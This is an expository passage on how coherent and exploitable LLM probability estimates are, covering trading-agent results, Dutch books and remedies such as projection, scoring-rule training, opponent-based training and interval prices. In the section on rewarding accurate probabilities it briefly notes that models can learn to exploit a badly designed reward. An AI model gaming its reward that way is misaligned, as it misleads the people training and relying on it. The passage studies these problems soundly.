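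Models have done no better in other markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) finds no sign that agents could predict the direction of prices in 3,505 accounts whose users had a model trade cryptocurrency with their own money for 21 days. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tests newer models on stocks and reports that no run had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained. But human traders often lose too. More than half of accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, so a trading loss does not show that a model forecasts worse than a typical person.

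### Setting a price and accepting one

These returns do not measure what an opponent could win at the models' own prices. In de Finetti's arrangement, the agent names the price and the opponent chooses the side. On an exchange, other people set the price and the model decides whether to trade.

When the market is accurate, an agent with inaccurate probabilities can lose much more by betting at his own prices than at market prices. An agent who gives a fair coin a 0.9 probability of heads loses heavily if he bets on heads at his own price, but breaks even on average at even odds. A model that trades at accurate prices therefore loses only its trading costs on average.

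Those costs can add up quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys a contract at 50 cents and can sell it only at 48 loses 4 percent of its money even if its forecast hasn't changed. The models in their test closed between 51 and 83 percent of their positions early, and Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades on Kalshi. Bad forecasts also contributed to the losses, mostly forecasts about the weather, which accounted for at least 71 percent of every model's settled positions. Losses on Polymarket were much smaller, but the test there was shorter and involved fewer trades, with one model making none, so the smaller losses are not good evidence that the models forecast better there.

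The results of the World Cup bets also depended on both forecasting and luck. The bookmakers' margin was about 5 percent, so a bettor with no special knowledge should expect to lose about that much. Favourites did unusually well, and betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have made a 10 percent profit. Claude, the only model to lose money, bet against the favourite 58 percent of the time and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Gemini and GPT-5.5 also lost money on their bets against favourites, while Grok made a profit on its five such bets.

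### What an opponent needs

An opponent can collect the profits calculated from a model's probabilities only if someone will bet or trade at the prices they imply, and a probability stated in a chat is not an offer to do so. A company might make such offers by letting software set odds, insurance premiums or contract prices directly from the model's probabilities, but it could still withdraw a quote or refuse a customer.

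The customer must also be free to choose which side of each bet to take. If the model's price for a claim and its negation is 0.6 each, a customer who can only buy would have to pay $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar. To exploit an inaccurate price, she needs to know whether it is too high or too low. For the weak Dutch book on a draw, she only needs to be able to take the side that costs nothing.

A gap between buying and selling prices removes small profits. If the company buys at s/2 below the model's probability and sells at s/2 above it, every bet costs the opponent s/2 more per unit of stake. A gap of twice the guaranteed profit is therefore enough to prevent every Dutch book. That gap averages about 0.4 cents for GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts and 40 cents for Mistral Small 3.2's. For comparison, *OpenMarket* (2026) reports a median gap of one cent on Polymarket contracts about whether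 a price will go up or down.

Offsetting inaccurate prices takes a much wider gap between the buying and selling prices. Claude Opus 4.5's lowest forecasts on the Kalshi questions were 14 percentage points too low on average, so the gap would have to be 28 cents. For the 0.9 quote on a fair coin, it would have to be 80 cents. Any gap eliminates the weak Dutch book on a draw, but if the gap is small and draws are common, the bet remains almost as profitable.

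Bet size also matters. In PolyBench, the profits of both successful models shrank as the basic stake rose from $10 to $1,000, because larger orders used up the best offers and the rest of each order was filled at worse prices. A company that quotes a model's probabilities can limit its losses in the same way, by accepting only small bets at each price.

The right to refuse bets protects against a Dutch book only if someone examines the bets together, which the model cannot do when each one arrives in a separate chat. Refusal is less useful against a better-informed opponent, since each losing bet looks fair or favourable by the model's own estimate.

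### Relying on the number without trading

Most people who ask a model for a probability use it to make a decision and never offer a bet at that price. An error in the probability harms them only if it changes what they do.

Suppose a user asks a model how likely a loss is and it answers 5 percent, when losses of this kind happen 19 percent of the time. If insurance costs 10 cents per dollar of cover, she declines it and is 9 cents per dollar worse off on average. The error does her no harm if insurance costs 3 cents, because she still buys it, or 25 cents, because she is right to refuse it. An opponent who could buy the same cover at the model's price of 5 cents would gain 14 cents per dollar on average, whatever insurers charge. Incoherence also matters less to this user, because she asks one question and never sees the other answers that would contradict it.

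That changes when the person offering the deal can consult the same model. Suppose a seller notices that events the model rates at 95 percent happen only 70 percent of the time. He can offer the user a $1 bet on such an event for 90 cents. The user is free to refuse, but she checks the model's probability and accepts because she expects to gain 5 cents. On average, she loses 20 cents. Li and colleagues warn that people tend to trust precise-looking probabilities more than their reliability justifies, especially in finance and policy.

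## Methods for making model probabilities less exploitable

A company that takes bets at a model's probabilities can protect itself with fees and limits, but it can also try to improve the probabilities. It can correct the model's answers, train the model to give better ones, or quote a range instead of a single number. Most of these methods are designed to prevent sure losses, and some make the other two kinds of loss more likely.

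### Correcting the answers afterwards

The easiest method is to adjust the model's probabilities without changing the model itself. This involves collecting its probabilities for a group of related claims, listing the logical relations between the claims, and moving the probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by squared distance. By the dominance theorem, this lowers the total Brier penalty however the events turn out.

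Dragonevskiy tried this on a small Qwen model's answers to 412 paired propositions about real things. He used the linear program that minimizes the largest adjustment, which generally moves both answers in a pair by the same amount. Accuracy rose from 0.527 to 0.612 on pairs consisting of a claim and its negation, but fell from 0.500 to 0.468 on pairs of two wordings of the same claim.

The fall in accuracy is consistent with the dominance theorem, because accuracy depends only on whether each probability is on the right side of one half. Suppose a true claim gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. The repair gives both wordings 0.45, which turns one right answer and one wrong answer into two wrong ones but lowers the total Brier penalty from 0.625 to 0.605. The fall in the experiment also amounts to fewer than 14 propositions, so it could be due to chance.

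Comparing a claim with its negation can correct a model's tendency to say yes, which averaging over rewordings can't do. A model with this bias might give 0.9 to a true claim and 0.6 to its negation. The repair subtracts 0.25 from each so that they sum to 1, leaving 0.65 and 0.35, which are both on the correct side of 0.5. The subtraction cancels the bias because the bias raised both numbers. Two wordings of the same claim share the bias, so it remains in their average.

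Projection is most useful when no single model is given the whole problem. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system that used four specialist models to predict which sector would produce the largest American AI startup IPO of 2026. Each model estimated the probability of one sector without being told that the four sectors covered every possibility, and the probabilities added up to 2.50. An opponent could sell the system a bet on each sector that paid $1 if it won, collect $2.50 in total, and pay back only $1.

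Kotawala then combined answers from four models on 1,876 groups of related questions. Between 33 and 94 percent of the groups were incoherent, depending on the logical relation between the questions. On 1,770 bets with known outcomes, a bettor who divided their money in proportion to the repaired forecasts would have ended each bet with about 12 percent more, on average, than one who used the unrepaired forecasts. The gain was only 0.6 percent for a bettor who corrected incoherent forecasts before betting. Three other remedies failed or made matters worse: letting the models look up information, telling them about the full list of outcomes, and asking another model to combine their answers.

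The repair also depends on whether the recorded outcomes satisfy the listed relations. Kotawala found clear improvements in the Brier score for negations, conjunctions and lists of exclusive outcomes, but only a borderline one for questions of the form "A or B". He attributes the weaker result to a few questions whose recorded outcomes were inconsistent with those of their parts. If a forecasting site settles "A or B" as false after A has happened, making the forecasts logically consistent can move them further from the recorded answers.

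Projection can also create a weak Dutch book while removing an ordinary one. If the four sectors had received 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the nearest coherent forecasts would be about 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 and 0, and the system would sell bets on the fourth sector for nothing. Requiring every projected probability to be at least 0.01 would prevent this, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

Dividing each number by the total avoids the problem, because it never turns a positive probability into 0. Here it gives 0.36, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.08. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses this idea to reduce overconfidence. The model writes several rivals to its original answer and states its confidence in each answer separately. The method then divides its confidence in the original by the total for all the answers. If a model is 90 percent confident of the original but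 also 60 and 30 percent confident of two rivals, its corrected confidence is 0.9/1.8, or 50 percent. According to the paper, models tend to agree with whatever claim they are shown when they know little about the subject, so high confidence in the rivals suggests that confidence in the original is also inflated.

But division does not have projection's guarantee. If two exclusive outcomes get 0.9 and 0.2, dividing gives about 0.82 and 0.18. When the first outcome happens, the total Brier penalty rises from 0.050 to 0.066, whereas projecting to 0.85 and 0.15 would have lowered it to 0.045. The quality of the corrected confidence also depends on how complete the list of rivals is, since the right answer may be missing from it.

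Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) extended after-the-fact correction to choices. According to Andrews, they built Dutch books against models' probabilities and "money pumps" against their preferences, then post-processed the outputs to remove both weaknesses. A money pump is a series of trades that exploits circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with. Coherent probabilities do not prevent this, so a company whose model makes trades as well as forecasts has to check both its preferences and its probabilities.

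The only information about the world that these corrections can add is what the model's other answers contain. If a model gives heads 0.9 and tails 0.1 on a fair coin, its forecasts are already coherent and projection leaves them unchanged.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Training with a proper scoring rule addresses that kind of error directly. It needs questions with known answers and changes the model so that its stated probabilities score better. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' trivia experiment and *Beyond Binary Rewards* both used this approach, although models can learn to exploit a badly designed reward.

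This training should also make forecasts more coherent, since the true chances of related events are always consistent with each other. Some evidence supports this. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which training on the outcomes of forecasting questions reduced violations in the consistency tests of Paleka and colleagues, although the reward did not depend on consistency.

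But a reward for one answer doesn't depend on the model's other answers, and small contradictions have little effect on a score. Suppose a model gives 0.55 to a claim and 0.55 to its negation. Adding the two answers reveals the contradiction immediately, because they sum to 1.1 instead of 1. Scoring them separately reveals much less. If claims of this kind are true half the time, changing one answer to 0.5 lowers its Brier penalty by 0.0025 on average. On any single question, the change raises or lowers the penalty by about 0.05, depending on the outcome, so it takes about 400 settled questions for the average improvement to be as large as its own standard error.

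Calibration is an even weaker guide. Suppose a forecaster is repeatedly asked for the probability that a coin will land heads, the probability that it will land tails, and the probability of each suit when a card is drawn from a full pack. Two of the six outcomes occur every time, so he is perfectly calibrated if he always answers ⅓. But an opponent can buy $1 bets on heads and tails from him for a total of 67 cents and collect a dollar. A proper score would at least reward changing the answers to ½ for each side of the coin and ¼ for each suit, whereas a calibration test would not reveal the problem.

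Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, looked for such failures with questions that take two steps to answer, such as where the writer of a certain book was born. Telling the model who wrote the book can only make the question easier, yet a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was less confident on the easier version in 31 percent of cases. The researchers measured confidence by how often 16 replies agreed, which may differ from the probability the model would state.

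The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion that common ways of improving calibration leave incoherence in place. Asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22 percent and its average violation of the multiplication law from 0.244 to 0.144. But the average difference between two wordings of a question fell only from 0.498 to 0.488, so an opponent who could choose the wording would have gained nearly as much as before.

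Score-based training has an uncertain effect on a model's exposure to weak Dutch books. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0 happens, so one such mistake in training is enough to discourage forecasts of 0. The Brier score discourages them much less. But if an event never happens in the training questions, both scores reward the model for moving its forecast closer to 0.

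### Training against an opponent

The third approach makes the opponent's profit part of the training. The model states prices for related claims, a program finds the most profitable book against them, and training adjusts the model to reduce the profit. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, the quantity to be minimised is

task error + λ × (opponent's profit) + μ × (Brier penalty),

where λ and μ set the importance of the last two terms. The task was to answer yes-or-no questions about facts.

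The first training experiment, E-A1, used the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and had no Brier term. The opponent could make a book either from a claim and its negation or from the same claim in the Russian and English formats. A simple formula gives the best book in either case, so the program did not have to search for it.

Across four runs, the median profit from negation on new claims fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a control trained on the task alone. But accuracy on new facts averaged only 0.789, against 0.862 for the control, and it varied between runs. One run became coherent and stayed accurate, while two others did no better than chance on questions that required chaining comparisons, such as working out who is oldest from a series of statements.

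Dragonevskiy found that runs failed in two ways. Some gave almost every claim a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. In both cases the opponent makes no profit, so the profit term scores them the same as good forecasts. The task was supposed to keep the answers informative, but it was too weak in these runs.

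Experiment E-A1b added the missing Brier term for claims whose truth was known, and reduced λ from 1 to 0.3. With ten runs each, the main version and its control gave much clearer results. In E-A3, Dragonevskiy repeated the training with the Brier term but without the opponent, to see whether the Brier term or the opponent was responsible.

| Training | Median profit, claim and negation | Mean profit, two formats |
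|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task only (control) | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task and Brier term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task, Brier term and opponent | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The full method did not reduce accuracy on new facts, which was 0.848 with the method and 0.832 for the control. Eight of the ten runs met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one got clearly worse and one narrowly missed the standard.

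In the comparison without the opponent, the Brier term accounted for part of the improvement on negation. This makes sense because the term trains a true claim towards 1 and its negation towards 0, and answers close to those targets add up to about 1. The term had no effect on differences between formats. Rewarding each answer for accuracy was therefore not enough to make the model assign consistent probabilities to a claim, and penalising the difference directly was much more effective.

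Even with the full method, bets between formats made a mean profit of about 4 cents per dollar staked. The median negation profit also understates what an opponent could gain, because she can choose to bet only on the most profitable pairs. When Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, the median negation profit was practically zero but the mean was 0.076, so some pairs must still have been very profitable.

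The improvement extended somewhat beyond the training examples. In E-A1b, the opponent had never used books on chains of comparisons in training, but its mean profit from them still fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015. For the control, which was trained on facts alone, the mean rose to 0.020, so that training had made the model less coherent about these comparisons. The Phi model also stayed fairly coherent when "it is false that" replaced the negation it had trained on. The opponent's median profit rose from almost nothing to 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. All these tests used sentences built from templates, so they do not show how the method would work on ordinary text.

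In the first part of Experiment E-A2, Dragonevskiy applied the method to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same settings. The method eliminated the median negation profit and roughly halved the profit between formats, from 0.059 to 0.030, but training was unstable. In one of the four runs, accuracy on facts fell to 51 percent, close to guessing. In a later trial, he halved λ in two runs and raised μ from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others, and accuracy stayed between 76 and 80 percent in all four. This suggests the original settings were wrong for the larger model, though four runs are too few to be sure.

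The second part replaced the exact formula with an opponent that learned which bets to make. This opponent, a small network, divided its stake among four real books and four decoys. Each decoy paired a claim with the negation of an unrelated claim, so it could never guarantee a profit. The network received only the prices and superficial features, such as whether the claims had words in common, yet it learned to put 75 percent of its money on real books, up from about 50. The 1.5-billion-parameter model became about as coherent when trained against this network as when trained against the exact formula, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower and more variable.

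A learned opponent is useful because ordinary text does not list the logical relations between claims. The opponent may still miss Dutch books that combine many claims, like the one about three voters. Finding every such book is too hard in general, so training can only protect a model from the kinds of book its opponent searches for.

This training does nothing to prevent weak Dutch books. A price of 0 for something possible gives the opponent no guaranteed profit, so the profit term does not penalize it. The Brier term can even push prices toward 0 and 1, since those are its targets. A model that is nearly certain of everything may also score well on coherence, for the reason shown by the informativeness check.

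### Penalties that need no outcomes

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from the linear program as a training penalty. The penalty covers books that combine many claims, which Dragonevskiy's opponent did not. Because the program does not require outcomes, a developer can invent events whose relations are known, ask a model for the probability of each, and calculate the penalty immediately.

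Questions of this kind are easy to produce, so Andrews suggests generating many of them, each in several wordings, and counting it as a violation when the model's probability changes with the wording. A second model could use earlier results to propose new questions where contradictions seem likely. Unlike Dragonevskiy, Andrews did not train a model this way.

Andrews and Sarkar recommend using the program to reward a whole set of answers. Asking GPT-OSS-120B related questions together made its answers almost perfectly coherent, which suggests that the model can reconcile related forecasts when it considers them together. Rewarding the set might teach it to do so even when asked only one question. The training questions would have to go into separate conversations, because otherwise the model could earn the reward just by matching its earlier answers.

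*Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) introduces a version of this training called "Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation", which penalises a model for the Dutch books that its answers allow under four templates. It produced more coherent answers than training on the Brier score, on questions both like and unlike those in the training data. This is good evidence that penalising contradictions removes them more effectively than rewarding correct answers does. The comparison concerns coherence, so it is not evidence of better forecasts.

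Andrews says explicitly that the penalty should accompany other training signals and cannot replace them. A model could avoid the penalty with any coherent probabilities, including terrible ones. The all-0.5 runs in E-A1 show what can happen when the other signals are too weak.

One of Andrews's other tests does not rule out weak Dutch books. A model gets a budget to spend on contracts that each pay out in one possible case, and the test checks whether its purchases fit a single set of probabilities and a single scale of value. The theorem behind the test, by Echenique and Saito, requires every case to have a positive probability. But any finite list of purchases by someone who gives a draw a probability of 0 could also come from someone who gives it a small enough positive probability, because neither would buy contracts on a draw at the prices offered. The purchases therefore don't show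 whether the model would give away contracts on a draw for nothing.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

All the methods so far produce one number for each claim. A model could instead give two, a lower price at which it would buy a bet and a higher one at which it would sell. The gap between them can be wider for questions on which the model has less information, whereas a flat fee creates the same gap for every question.

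Suppose a model would buy a bet that pays $1 if it rains for 30 cents and sell one for 60 cents, and quotes the same prices for a bet on no rain. An opponent who buys both bets pays $1.20 to receive $1, and one who sells both gets 60 cents and owes $1, so neither can exploit the model.

Dragonevskiy takes the general condition from Peter Walley: intervals are safe from a Dutch book exactly when at least one coherent set of probabilities lies within them. Such a set is enough for safety because, by its probabilities, every bet the agent accepts is fair or favourable, as in the proof that coherent quotients are safe. If the probabilities are also regular, the same argument rules out weak Dutch books. An interval from 0 to 0.05 for a draw can therefore be safe from a weak Dutch book where a single price of 0 is not, because the agent charges something for the bet.

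Intervals for some claims also imply intervals for others. If the probability of a home win is between 0.4 and 0.5 and that of a draw is between 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of an away win must be between 0.2 and 0.4. In more complicated cases, two linear programs find the implied interval, one for each end.

Quoting intervals is the only method here that deals with ignorance as well as contradiction. In Salmon's urn example, the single quotient for red is ½ both before and after the large sample, but an interval could narrow from 0.2 to 0.8 before the sample to 0.48 to 0.52 after it. Intervals also reduce ordinary losses, because an opponent who repeatedly bets on one kind of event can expect a profit only if the event's frequency lies outside the interval. Of the Kalshi events that Claude Opus 4.5 rated least likely, 19 percent happened, so quoting 0 to 20 percent for them would have prevented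 the average loss.

It is hard to train a model to choose sensible interval widths. If training penalises only the opponent's profit, the model can avoid all losses by quoting 0 to 1 for every claim, which is the interval version of always answering 0.5. Dragonevskiy suggests rewarding narrow intervals while adding opponents who bet on questions with known answers and profit when an interval is narrower than the evidence justifies. He conjectures that the widths would then come to match the model's real uncertainty, but he has not tested this.

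Even a sensible probability interval may not be enough for a user to make a decision. If insurance costs 10 cents per dollar of cover and the model's interval for the chance of a loss is 5 to 19 percent, the insurance could be a good or a bad buy.
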